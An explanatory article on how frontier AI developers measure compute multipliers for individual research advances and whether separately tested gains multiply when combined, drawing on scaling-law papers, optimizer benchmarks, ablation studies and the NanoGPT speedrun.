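# Forecasting the combined effect of separate research advances in frontier AI laboratories

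## How research advances become a new model

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each new model combines many separate research advances, such as cleaner training data or a better rule for adjusting the model during training. Researchers usually test each advance by itself, using a tiny fraction of the computing power of the final training run. The developer then uses the advances that pass together in the final run. Forecasting their combined effect means estimating, before that run, how much better the new model will be than one the developer could train with its old methods.

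### Training, loss and scaling laws

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, a program runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that follow, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make those tokens more probable. The rule for making these adjustments is called the optimizer.

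The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large sample of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in ten would have a loss of about 2.3.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its most important part today is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces whole answers, a checking program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In 2024 developers began to use RL on a larger scale to train models to reason at length before answering. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* as a second kind of scaling on which every company was still spending little. How much of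 a budget should go to RL is a research question. In experiments on small models, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that the best share was about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters and about 28% for one with 680 million.

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic in a training run, which researchers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. In pretraining, it grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Small academic experiments may use 10^18 FLOP or less, while a large commercial run can pass 10^25, ten million times as much.

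A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates loss, or some other score, to training compute, model size or data. The form that matters most here has compute as its only input:

L = E + A·C^(−b)

L is the loss at the end of training and C is the training compute. E is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer uses, because nobody can predict the next word with certainty. A sets the size of the reducible part, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, A and b from a series of smaller runs. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 from the results of its small language models and fitted a power law to what was left.

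In an invented example with E kept at 1.9, A at 79 and b at 0.1, a run of 10^22 FLOP ends at a loss of 2.40, a run of 10^23 at 2.30 and a run of 10^25 at 2.15. Every tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining reducible loss, so each equal step of improvement requires more additional compute than the last.

A curve of this kind applies to one recipe, and its constants change if the recipe does. A recipe is the full set of choices that defines how a model is trained: architecture, optimizer, data, schedule and RL method. The curve also assumes that the developer divides its compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting comparatively little of any extra compute into data, but in 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that data and parameters should grow in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues recount that later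 work traced the earlier error partly to the small size of the models behind it, which shows that extrapolating from small runs can mislead even experts.

### One advance, from experiment to release

A researcher at such a company might test a new optimizer in March by training two small models at about 10^19 FLOP each. One follows the company's existing recipe, called the baseline, and the other differs only in the optimizer. If the second model reaches the baseline's final loss with a sixth less compute, the baseline needed 1.2 times as much compute for the same result. This factor is the optimizer's compute multiplier, also called the compute-equivalent gain in many papers. Measuring it well takes more than two runs.

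In April and May her team repeats the comparison at 10^20, 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP, a series of increasingly large runs called a scaling ladder. The team fits one curve to the baseline and another to the new optimizer, and extends both to the size of the planned run, which is a thousand times larger than the largest test. Many candidates fail at this stage. Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as quoted in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Small tests can also lead a team to reject an idea that would work at a larger scale. Epoch AI suggests that training a model to reason would probably have been a waste of time at the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and became important only with much larger models.

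The optimizer passes its tests, and in June the company settles the recipe for its next model. The evidence so far is about the optimizer alone. Now it has to work with a new data filter, a changed architecture and whatever else has passed its own tests, and some of these changes may remove the same inefficiency or need different settings. The team can test the combination on a small scale, but testing it at full size means paying for the full run.

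The large run takes July to September, and its success is still uncertain. Amodei writes that companies use some of their chips to train larger models that are not yet ready or that needed more than one attempt. He adds that a company owns far more chips than its headline models require, and that the rest go mostly to the research behind those models. Post-training follows in October. It can contribute as much to a new model as a larger pretraining run, and sometimes replaces one. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

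In November the company's staff start using the finished model, while teams test it for safety and prepare the computers that will serve it to customers. The company releases the model in January, ten months after the first experiment.

Research continued throughout this time. Suppose that a better data filter passed its tests in July, a month after the company had settled the recipe. The filter is an uncombined advance, meaning a method that has passed the laboratory's tests but is not yet part of any fully trained model. On 1 December the company therefore has a released model based on an earlier year's research, an unreleased model that contains the new optimizer and everything else that was ready by June, and the uncombined advances of the past six months, which exist only as code, small models and fitted curves.

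Unreleased models exist. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research in 2026. The Indian Express reported that November, in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that METR had described three unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic had finished training them in July, in August to September, and in September to October. METR also listed an unreleased model from 2022, so a finished model does not always become a product. The number of unreleased models is separate from the internal lead, which is how far the best unreleased model is ahead of the best released one.

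### Compute multipliers and the yearly rate of progress

On the invented curve above, a multiplier of 1.2 lowers the loss of a run of 10^25 FLOP only slightly, from 2.150 to 2.145. To get the same reduction with the old recipe, the developer would have to buy 20% more compute, which would add $20 million to a run costing $100 million.

Amodei gave the best-known insider account of how large such gains are in January 2025, responding to the excitement over DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had come close to the performance of American models at a lower training cost. In his example, a 2x innovation lets a developer score 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds many such innovations, frequently small ones (about 1.2x), sometimes medium-sized ones (about 2x), and occasionally very large ones (about 10x). Companies spend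 the savings on training a more capable model for the same money or more.

He gave two figures for the yearly total. A 2020 paper by his team had suggested about 1.68x a year, and he guessed that the rate had since risen to perhaps 4x. The older figure has a narrow basis. It appears to come from Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, or about 1.7x a year. He was unusually well placed to guess the newer figure, but he gave no method for it. The higher rate also supports his argument, because the faster costs normally fall, the more ordinary DeepSeek's cheap model looks. He also uses "compute multiplier" loosely, to include better use of hardware and even new generations of chips, whereas the research literature usually counts only what changes the training compute required.

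Still, the sizes he gives for individual gains are consistent with his rate, provided that the gains multiply. Eight small gains of 1.2x would then make a little over 4x, and two medium gains of 2x would make exactly 4x. Whether gains do multiply is an open question.

Effective compute is the amount of compute that a fixed baseline recipe would need to match a training run's result. Researchers calculate it by multiplying the compute actually used by the total efficiency gain. A run of 10^25 FLOP with a recipe four times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 4 × 10^25 FLOP. The yearly growth of effective compute is sometimes confused with the rate of algorithmic progress, but it also includes growth in the compute actually used. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts this growth at about 10x a year, by multiplying 1.5x for better hardware, 2.5x for higher spending and 3x for better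 algorithms, and rounding down. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, a self-described speculative post, uses about 15x a year for overall progress.

That rate is hard to measure because nobody outside the companies can observe it directly. Researchers usually infer it from the part of the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists estimate technological progress from the growth that capital and labour leave unexplained. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single capability scale. Within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, the models shared a recipe but differed in compute, and capability rose on average by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute.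 The best models of the period improved by about 0.297 units a year more than their growing compute would account for. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 and taking the exponential gives about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year.

The weak point is the slope of 0.168, which is estimated from three families of four models each. LLaMA 2 alone would give 4x a year and LLaMA 3.1 alone 20x. Across all three families, the uncertainty ranges from 1x, meaning no progress, to 50x.

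Epoch AI surveyed the published estimates in February 2026, and its best guess was that efficiency improves about 10x a year with post-training included, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Anson Ho, who wrote the survey, acknowledged that the estimate is rough because companies often keep their training compute secret, benchmarks become too easy within a few years, and hardly any public data exist on post-training compute. He also found it hard to believe that efficiency rose a million-fold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, as 10x a year would imply, because the two models' algorithms are not that different. Better data probably explain much of the discrepancy, as may a few methods whose efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run.

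Other estimates fall on either side. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the model that has reached each level of capability with the least training compute so far, and one way of averaging the resulting trends gives 60x a year. This is the rate at which others can catch up with a level already reached, and the frontier itself may move at a different rate. At the low end, Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates into about 2.5x a year, with a range from roughly 1.5x to 7.5x. He is mainly interested in the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance, which is related to training efficiency but can change at a different rate.

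Training methods have almost certainly been improving severalfold each year, but the public evidence does not support a more exact estimate. Even an exact rate would be of limited use for judging any one company, because it would be an average over models that outsiders have been able to test, and those models do not contain advances that have yet to be combined into a new model.

The company has its ladders, its fitted curves and a multiplier for each advance on its list. Can it use these to forecast the total effect of advances it has not yet combined, before it pays for the large run? If so, what does it know about its next models that outsiders do not? Anthropic appears to consider some of this knowledge valuable. Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative,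 explaining that the removed information could speed up other developers.

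## Measuring what one advance is worth

A forecast of the next model begins with a compute multiplier for each advance on the company's list. Researchers estimate these multipliers from fitted curves, and small errors in the curves cause large errors in the multipliers, especially when the final run is thousands of times larger than the test runs.

### From two curves to one number

Researchers first tune the baseline by searching for the settings, or hyperparameters, that give it the lowest loss. The most important is the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters. A badly tuned baseline makes almost any new method look good. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the GPT-3 recipe, which OpenAI published in 2020 and several later papers used as their baseline. Changing only the recipe's learning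 rate made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast.

The new recipe needs its own tuning because its best settings may differ from the old recipe's. AdamW, the standard optimizer, works best with a weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) of about 0.1, while Lion, a similar optimizer, needs about 0.6. Giving both the same value would make one of them perform worse than it could.

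The researchers then train both recipes at every size on the scaling ladder and measure the loss on the same held-out text. Each measurement must come from a finished run, because the recipe that is ahead halfway through may not be ahead at the end. Training programs usually lower the learning rate towards the end, and Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers can cross several times while this happens.

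Finally, the researchers fit a scaling law to each recipe's final losses and choose a loss L that both recipes can reach. The compute multiplier at that loss is

M(L) = C_baseline(L) / C_new(L)

C_baseline(L) is the compute at which the baseline's curve reaches L, and C_new(L) is the compute at which the new recipe's curve does.

The formula assumes the two losses are comparable. This is a problem for better training data and for new tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens), because the loss depends on both the text and the way it is split. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of their experiments and took figures of up to 3x for data and 1.68x for tokenizers from other papers. They judged both figures too uncertain to include in their main totals.

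### A small cut in loss and a small change in slope

On the curve L = E + A·C^(−b), multiplying the compute by M multiplies the reducible loss, the part above E, by M^(−b). Suppose that b is 0.05 and that the new method's reducible loss is 1% lower than the baseline's at the same compute. The baseline catches up when M^(−0.05) = 0.99, so

M = 0.99^(−1/0.05) = 0.99^(−20) ≈ 1.22

A 1% cut in reducible loss is therefore worth 22% more compute. This figure depends heavily on the exponent b. With the value of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern Transformer, the same cut is worth only 11% more compute.

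This calculation covers one size of run. If the new method also has a different exponent, the multiplier changes with scale. Setting the two curves equal gives the multiplier for a run k times as large as the test:

M(k) = 1.22 · k^((b_new − 0.05) / 0.05)

The same test result, 1.22x, can precede a larger gain or almost none, depending on the new method's exponent. If the final run uses 10,000 times the compute of the test and the new exponent is 0.051, the extra factor is 10,000^0.02, or about 1.20, and the multiplier grows to about 1.47x. If the exponent is 0.049, the multiplier shrinks to about 1.02x. Below about 0.0489, the new method would do worse than the old one.

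A difference of 0.001 in the exponent is hard to detect in small runs. Suppose the ladder spans a factor of 1,000 in compute, and at the top the baseline's reducible loss is 0.5 and the new method's is 1% lower, a gap of 0.005. At the bottom, the gap would be about 0.002 if the new exponent is 0.051 and about 0.012 if it is 0.049. The team has to tell these two gaps apart to know whether to expect 1.47x or 1.02x.

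Two runs of the same recipe can differ by nearly as much as the gap the team wants to measure, which is 0.005 at the top of the ladder. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) trained a 223-million-parameter baseline five times, and its loss averaged 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the company's runs vary as much, the difference between one run of each recipe has a standard deviation of about 0.007, which is larger than the gap. An error of one standard deviation either way would put the multiplier between 0.92x and 1.63x. Averaging 25 pairs of runs would reduce the noise to a fifth, but runs at the top of the ladder are expensive.

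Repeating the runs does not reduce errors in tuning. Wen and colleagues, who tuned more carefully than most, accepted a new setting only if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, and they treated any configuration within 0.0064 of the best loss as approximately optimal. On the invented curve above, a loss difference of 0.0064 corresponds to a multiplier of about 1.3. Gundlach and colleagues report statistical uncertainties of up to ±0.001 on their fitted exponents, as large as the difference in the example. They expect tuning and the choice of dataset to cause larger errors than the fitting.

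### Optimizer speed-ups under fair tuning

Optimizers are the best-studied case, because researchers have proposed many replacements for AdamW and usually claim that theirs trains a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Few large models used any of these replacements when Wen and colleagues wrote their paper. The paper names one exception, Kimi K2, a Chinese model trained with a version of the Muon optimizer.

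To test the claims, Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They varied the amount of training data from the roughly 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended to eight times as many. They tuned each optimizer by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping the changes that helped, until no further change did. This took too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so they predicted the best settings for that size from the trend in the smaller models.

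They then fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against its training data for each model size, and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would have needed to match each competitor. At a fixed model size, compute is proportional to data, so the ratio of that amount to the data the competitor used is in effect a compute multiplier. This multiplier ignores the extra arithmetic that some optimizers do at each step, which good programming can keep below 10%.

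None of the optimizers tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest, including Muon and Soap, adjust whole matrices of parameters together, whereas AdamW adjusts each parameter separately. Their advantage fell from about 1.4x in the smallest models to about 1.1x at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. For a given model size, however, the advantage grew with the amount of data, so the advantage in a larger run depends on whether the developer uses the extra compute for more parameters or more tokens.

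Three months later, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) disputed the decline. It reported that Muon, Soap and a third matrix-based optimizer, Shampoo, kept an advantage of about 1.4x over a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers got a different result by scaling the learning rate for larger models with a theoretical rule known as μP and reducing the weight decay in proportion to the model's width. They argue that without good scaling rules, the benefit of these optimizers shrinks because their settings become worse as the model grows.

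This explanation is plausible. Wen and colleagues checked their predicted settings against a full search at 1.2 billion parameters only for AdamW, where the predictions came within 0.003 of the best loss. If the prediction for Muon was less accurate, part of the decline is an artefact of the tuning. But only one of Muon's settings, the learning rate, needed adjusting with size, which leaves less room for error. Neither study went beyond 1.4 billion parameters, so how these optimizers behave at the frontier is not publicly known.

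The dispute also affects how a company should interpret results from its own ladder. If a multiplier falls from one rung to the next, the cause may be the method itself or settings that the team carried over from smaller models. Better tuning could recover the gain only in the second case, so the two explanations lead to different forecasts.

### Gains that grow or shrink with scale

A gain is scale-dependent if its compute multiplier changes as training compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues suspected that such gains explain most of the field's progress. Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that language-model training improved by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. If many separate advances produced that improvement, removing them one at a time from a modern model should show which ones it came from.

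Gundlach and colleagues tried this on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. The Transformer is the architecture behind almost all current language models. Its central operation, attention, lets the model combine information from different tokens in a text. They changed one component at a time, tried several learning rates for each version, and measured the compute that each needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the gains were small:

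- A newer activation function, SwiGLU, was worth 1.17x over the older GeLU. Activation functions are the simple non-linear steps between a model's matrix multiplications.
- Rotary encoding, a way of representing the positions of tokens, was worth 1.44x over the method in the original Transformer.
- Normalization keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range. Moving it from after each block to before it was worth 1.87x, and simplifying the calculation added 1.09x.
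- AdamW was worth 1.67x over stochastic gradient descent, a simpler and older optimizer.
- The choice among common learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5%.

The researchers estimate a total gain of less than 100x at this scale, far below 22,000x, even with generous allowances for better data, better tokenizers and other changes they could not test.

They therefore turned to architecture and compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the leading type of language model before 2017, which processes text one token at a time. They trained both at a range of sizes up to 29 million parameters and fitted a curve to each. The curve's exponent was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. At a loss of 5.3 the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a loss of 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating the curves to the larger compute budgets of 2017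 gives a gap of about 77 times.

An exponent gap of 0.026 is easy to detect. Over a thousandfold range of compute it changes the reducible loss by about 16%, far more than the noise between runs. A company's ladder would show another advance like the Transformer if it extended far enough for the curves to separate. Most of the advances that companies combine are much smaller, and their slopes are usually too uncertain to rule out the errors in the worked example.

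A gain can also vary with scale without a constant difference in slope. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from correcting Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data, assuming that the loss function fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues is correct. Their formula gives a multiplier of about 1.5x for a run of 10^17 FLOP, about 1.0x at 10^19, 3.7x at 1.3 × 10^22 and about 18x at 10^24. A team that ran tests only from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP would have seen the gain disappear, and would probably have dropped an idea that is very valuable in large runs.

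Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360x over the LSTM at 2023 compute levels. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers contributes 352x, a better division of compute contributes 3.7x, and everything else they counted contributes 2.6x after a correction for overlap. The first two gains depend on the amount of compute, and together they make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply. At 10^16 FLOP, progress since 2012 may amount to only about 20x.

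The total of 3,360x is uncertain because it extrapolates curves from tiny models to a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. With the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, changing the exponent gap by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485x to 35,860x. Researchers have also spent much less effort on scaling LSTMs than on scaling Transformers, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The scale-dependent share is more robust than the total and stays above half throughout this range.

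Advances labeled "scale-invariant" may also depend somewhat on scale. Gundlach and colleagues built a second Transformer without the newer activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule, and fitted an exponent of 0.089 to it, against 0.093 for the modern version. They treat the difference as negligible, which is reasonable given how much larger the difference is for the LSTM. But if the fitted exponents are accurate, the multiplier would grow by a factor of about 1.9 between 10^16 and 10^22 FLOP, which is enough to matter to a developer planning a single run.

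The choice of baseline also matters when gains depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. If each model is trained with more compute than the last, the multiplier rises by about 63% a year when they compare the series with an LSTM, but it stays at 2x when they compare it with an ordinary Transformer, so the rate of progress is zero. A company forecasting its next model should therefore measure every advance against its current recipe, because a comparison with an older one would include gains the company already has.

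### The same methods at two sizes

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, studied whether AI could keep improving if governments restricted access to advanced chips. To examine scale dependence, they tested individual methods on a compact model with about 50 million parameters and a full model with about 110 million. Each run lasted 50,000 steps, and a method's multiplier was 50,000 divided by the number of steps it needed to reach the baseline's final loss. If a method never reached that loss, they calculated the ratio at the lowest loss it did reach.

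| Method | What it changes | Compact model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | Keeps the numbers inside the model in a stable range | 1.836x | 1.421x |
| Rotary encoding | Represents the positions of tokens | 1.870x | 1.350x |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up attention on the chip without changing its result | 1.063x | 1.000x |
| Multi-query attention | Shares parts of the attention calculation to save memory | 0.673x | 0.931x |
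| Sparse attention | Lets each token use only some of the earlier tokens | 0.515x | 0.964x |

Sanderson and colleagues call the first three methods compute-independent because they do not need much compute to work. Yet the multipliers for layer normalization and rotary encoding fell substantially when the model doubled in size, and the combined multiplier for all three methods fell from 3.483x to 1.800x. Multi-query and sparse attention were harmful in the compact model and close to neutral in the full one. The researchers interpret this as the beginning of a gain that would appear at larger scale, but two sizes cannot establish a trend, and neither method was useful in the full model.

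Another weakness of the experiment is that its multipliers come from the middle of a run, which Wen and colleagues advise against. Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. In the full model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and the baseline 3.542, so by the study's definition the multiplier should be at least 1, but the reported value is 0.964x. The same is true of multi-query attention, by a smaller margin. The apparent improvement with scale may therefore be understated, or either the losses or the multipliers may be wrong.

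Comparing the two papers gives some idea of how uncertain a published multiplier is. Rotary encoding now has estimates of 1.35x, 1.44x and 1.87x, plus one of 1.7x that Sanderson and colleagues derive from the paper that introduced it. The estimates for mixture of experts differ much more. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7x to 11x, and Gundlach and colleagues at most 2x. The 11x figure comes from comparing the chip hours of DeepSeek-V3 and a Llama model, which Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge differed in many other ways. The lower estimate deserves more weight because it relies mainly on comparisons at equal compute.

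### Gains that disappear in another laboratory

Many published advances have no measurable multiplier when somebody else tests them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues, most of them at Google, rebuilt dozens of proposed changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them at about equal size or equal compute. Most made no meaningful difference. The exceptions were minor changes such as better activation functions, changes that added parameters or slowed training, and methods that had originated in the same codebase. The last group suggests that a gain can depend on unreported details of the software.

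Poor reimplementation is an unlikely explanation. Narang and colleagues asked the inventors of 12 of the methods to check the code, and all six who replied confirmed it was correct. Insufficient tuning is harder to rule out, because every method used the same hyperparameters. When the team tried 25 configurations of one method, the Universal Transformer, the best lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still well above the baseline's 2.182.

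In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) at Tencent repeated the exercise with newer methods and larger models. They tested 19 modifications at 1.2 billion parameters and judged them by their average score on 12 benchmarks instead of by loss. Six looked better than the baseline, but only two of those passed a stricter statistical threshold, which matters because some of so many tests will succeed by luck. One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters. Training broke down between steps 2,800 and 3,500 in all three attempts, each with a different random starting point. A fitted curve cannot predict such a failure, because it assumes that the larger run will finish.

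These results are compatible with the more favourable ones for optimizers because the studies measured different things. Narang and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues kept the recipe fixed, so they measured whether a change helps without further tuning. Wen and colleagues tuned each method and measured how much it helps at its best. A developer can tune its candidates on the ladder, so it can hope for gains closer to those Wen and colleagues measured. But it can seldom afford to repeat the final run, so a method that works only with exactly the right settings is risky. Zhao and colleagues accept that better tuning might rescue HybridNorm, and that some methods may help only in models much larger than theirs.

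They trained seven promising modifications successfully at both sizes, and these results are the part of their study most relevant to forecasting. All seven beat the baseline at both 1.2 billion and 3 billion parameters, but their order changed greatly. The method that ranked first of the seven at the smaller size ranked sixth at the larger, and the one that ranked sixth ranked first. Some of this reshuffling must be noise, since most of the results come from a single run. All seven margins were also wider at 3 billion parameters. The gains may really have grown, or the single baseline run at that size may have performed unusually badly, which would make every method look better. On this evidence, a small test predicts fairly well whether an advance will help at the next size, but not how large the gain will be.

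## Whether separate gains multiply when combined

The simplest forecast of a new model multiplies the compute multipliers of all the advances on the company's list. Ten advances of 1.2x each would make the new recipe 6.2 times as efficient as the old one. If each were worth only 1.15x when combined with the others, the total would be 4.0x, more than a third lower, even though the difference for each advance would be too small to notice in any single test.

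### Measuring an interaction

Let M_A and M_B be the multipliers of two advances when researchers add each one separately to the baseline, and let M_AB be the multiplier when they add both. The interaction between the two is

I = ln M_AB − ln M_A − ln M_B

The interaction between two gains is the natural log of the ratio of their measured combined multiplier to the product of their separate multipliers. It is zero if the gains multiply exactly, negative if the pair achieves less than the product, and positive if it achieves more. For example, if the separate multipliers are 1.3 and 1.2, the predicted multiplier for the pair is 1.56. If the measured multiplier is 1.45, the interaction is ln(1.45/1.56), or about −0.07, so the pair is about 7% less efficient than predicted.

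A loss of this size is very hard to detect. Calculating I requires running four recipes (the baseline, A alone, B alone and both together), and the noise from all four makes the standard deviation of I √2 times that of a single multiplier. With the run-to-run noise assumed earlier for a 1% cut in loss, the standard deviation of I from one set of four runs would be about 0.4. The team would need about 30 sets just to make the noise as small as the effect.

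Two methods yield less than the product of their separate gains when they remove the same inefficiency. For example, a data filter might delete pages the model learns nothing from, while another method skips uninformative passages during training. If the filter already removes every passage the second method would skip, separate gains of 1.3x and 1.2x combine to only 1.3x, not 1.56x.

The two methods may also need different settings. If an optimizer works best at a high learning rate and a new architecture becomes unstable there, the team has to compromise and lose part of both gains. Even a well-established method's benefit depends on what it is combined with. Adam, the optimizer from which AdamW derives, speeds up Transformer training, but Gundlach and colleagues point out that most of the best LSTMs used older optimizers. Retuning can recover a loss caused by settings, but not one caused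 by overlap.

Interactions are positive when one method makes another possible. A normalization technique may do little by itself but keep training stable at a learning rate that would otherwise ruin the run. A company that tested the higher learning rate alone would reject it, so it would be left off any list of advances that had passed separate tests.

### Removing components singly and together

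Researchers can also work backwards from a finished recipe. In a leave-one-out ablation, they remove one component and measure how much more compute the reduced recipe needs. In a joint ablation, they remove several components together.

Leave-one-out figures differ from the multipliers that researchers get by adding each advance to the baseline separately. In the example above, removing A leaves only B, so A appears to give a gain of 1.45/1.2, or 1.21x, instead of 1.3x. Similarly, B appears to give 1.12x instead of 1.2x. The product of these leave-one-out figures, 1.35x, understates the joint gain of 1.45x, while the product of the separate additions, 1.56x, overstates it. When the interaction is positive, these errors are reversed.

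Leave-one-out ablation is most misleading when advances overlap completely. If two data filters each give a 1.2x gain alone but delete the same pages, removing either one changes nothing. Both then look useless, but a team that dropped both would lose the whole 1.2x. Removing both in a joint ablation would reveal the 1.2x gain but not which filter to keep. A full account requires testing every subset, which means 1,024 recipes for ten advances.

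### Four Transformer improvements

Gundlach and colleagues removed the newer activation function, position encoding, normalization and learning-rate schedule from a modern Transformer, both one at a time and together. Removing all four gives the older-style Transformer mentioned earlier, which they call "Retro". The efficiency gains estimated from the separate removals multiply to 3.55x, but at a loss of 5.3 the modern Transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as Retro.

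They report a similar discrepancy for the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer, with 21.7x predicted and 7.9x measured. This adds almost no new evidence, because the prediction multiplies the measured step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer by the same 3.55x and is therefore too high by about the same factor, roughly 2.7.

The size of the shortfall is uncertain. The 1.33x comes from curves fitted to results from 10^16 FLOP upwards, then extended down to a loss that a Transformer reaches at about 10^15 FLOP. A footnote in the paper gives 2.7x based on individual training curves, which reduces the shortfall from more than 60% to 24%. The 2.7x figure is the fairer comparison, because the single-removal figures also come from one small model rather than from fitted scaling laws. Tuning may explain some of the remaining shortfall, because the Retro Transformer had its own learning-rate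 search across many model sizes, whereas most single removals were tuned over only three learning rates.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that removing one part of a system does more harm when the other parts depend on it. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. In the formula above, this is a positive interaction, because the components are worth more together than separately.

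Companies usually add candidates to an existing recipe instead of removing them from a finished one, so the result does not show that their forecasts are too high. If components interact only in pairs, the product of the separate additions equals the square of the joint gain divided by the product of the removals. That gives 2.7²/3.55, or about 2.1x, so a team that had tested the four changes singly on the Retro Transformer would have forecast too small a gain. With a joint gain of 1.33x, the same calculation gives 0.5x, meaning that the changes would have done harm when added separately. This is hard to believe of methods that researchers introduced and adopted separately, which is another reason to prefer the 2.7x figure. The paper includes no test of separate additions, which could settle the matter.

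### The NanoGPT speedrun

The best public record of advances stacked on one another is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants have eight Nvidia H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 or less on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. They must submit enough runs to show that the average loss meets the target at a significance level of 1%. They may do almost anything except change the training text or its order, or use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but require long preparation.

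The first training time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes, from a reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. By April 2026, contributors had set 82 records and made training 33 times as fast. In June, Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claimed that the company's automated research system had reduced the time further. Wang (2026) gives the system's time as 77.34 seconds, compared with a previous best of 79.7 seconds, which would make it about 35 times as fast as the first run.

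The five largest steps all came in the first six months:

| Record | Main changes | Minutes before | Minutes after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45.0 | 31.4 | 1.43x |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 | 24.9 | 1.26x |
| 5 | New activation function, new starting values for some parameters, normalized attention inputs | 22.3 | 15.2 | 1.47x |
| 9 | Extra connections between layers, a gradual start for the optimizer's momentum, a cap on output scores | 10.8 | 8.2 | 1.32x |
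| 12 | Faster software for attention over much longer texts | 7.2 | 5.03 | 1.43x |

Together these five steps made training five times as fast, which is almost half of the total improvement on a logarithmic scale.

The speed-ups of successive records always multiply exactly to the total speed-up, because each is measured against the previous record. The contest therefore does not test whether gains measured separately would multiply. To test that, someone would have to add each change alone to the original 45-minute program. The records also omit any idea that duplicated an earlier one, because it would not have made the program faster.

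The records show that compatible advances have not run out. METR (2026) calculated in July that training time had fallen by 57% since record 19, set in January 2025, through many contributions of no more than 8% each. The average percentage gain per record stayed steady, as did the human effort behind each 1% of improvement. METR put that effort very roughly at 16 hours, based on interviews with two contributors and estimates by a language model. If new ideas mostly overlapped with old ones, the gains should have shrunk or taken more effort. This is only modest evidence against heavy overlap, because contributors choose ideas that suit the current program and say that most of their time goes into failures.

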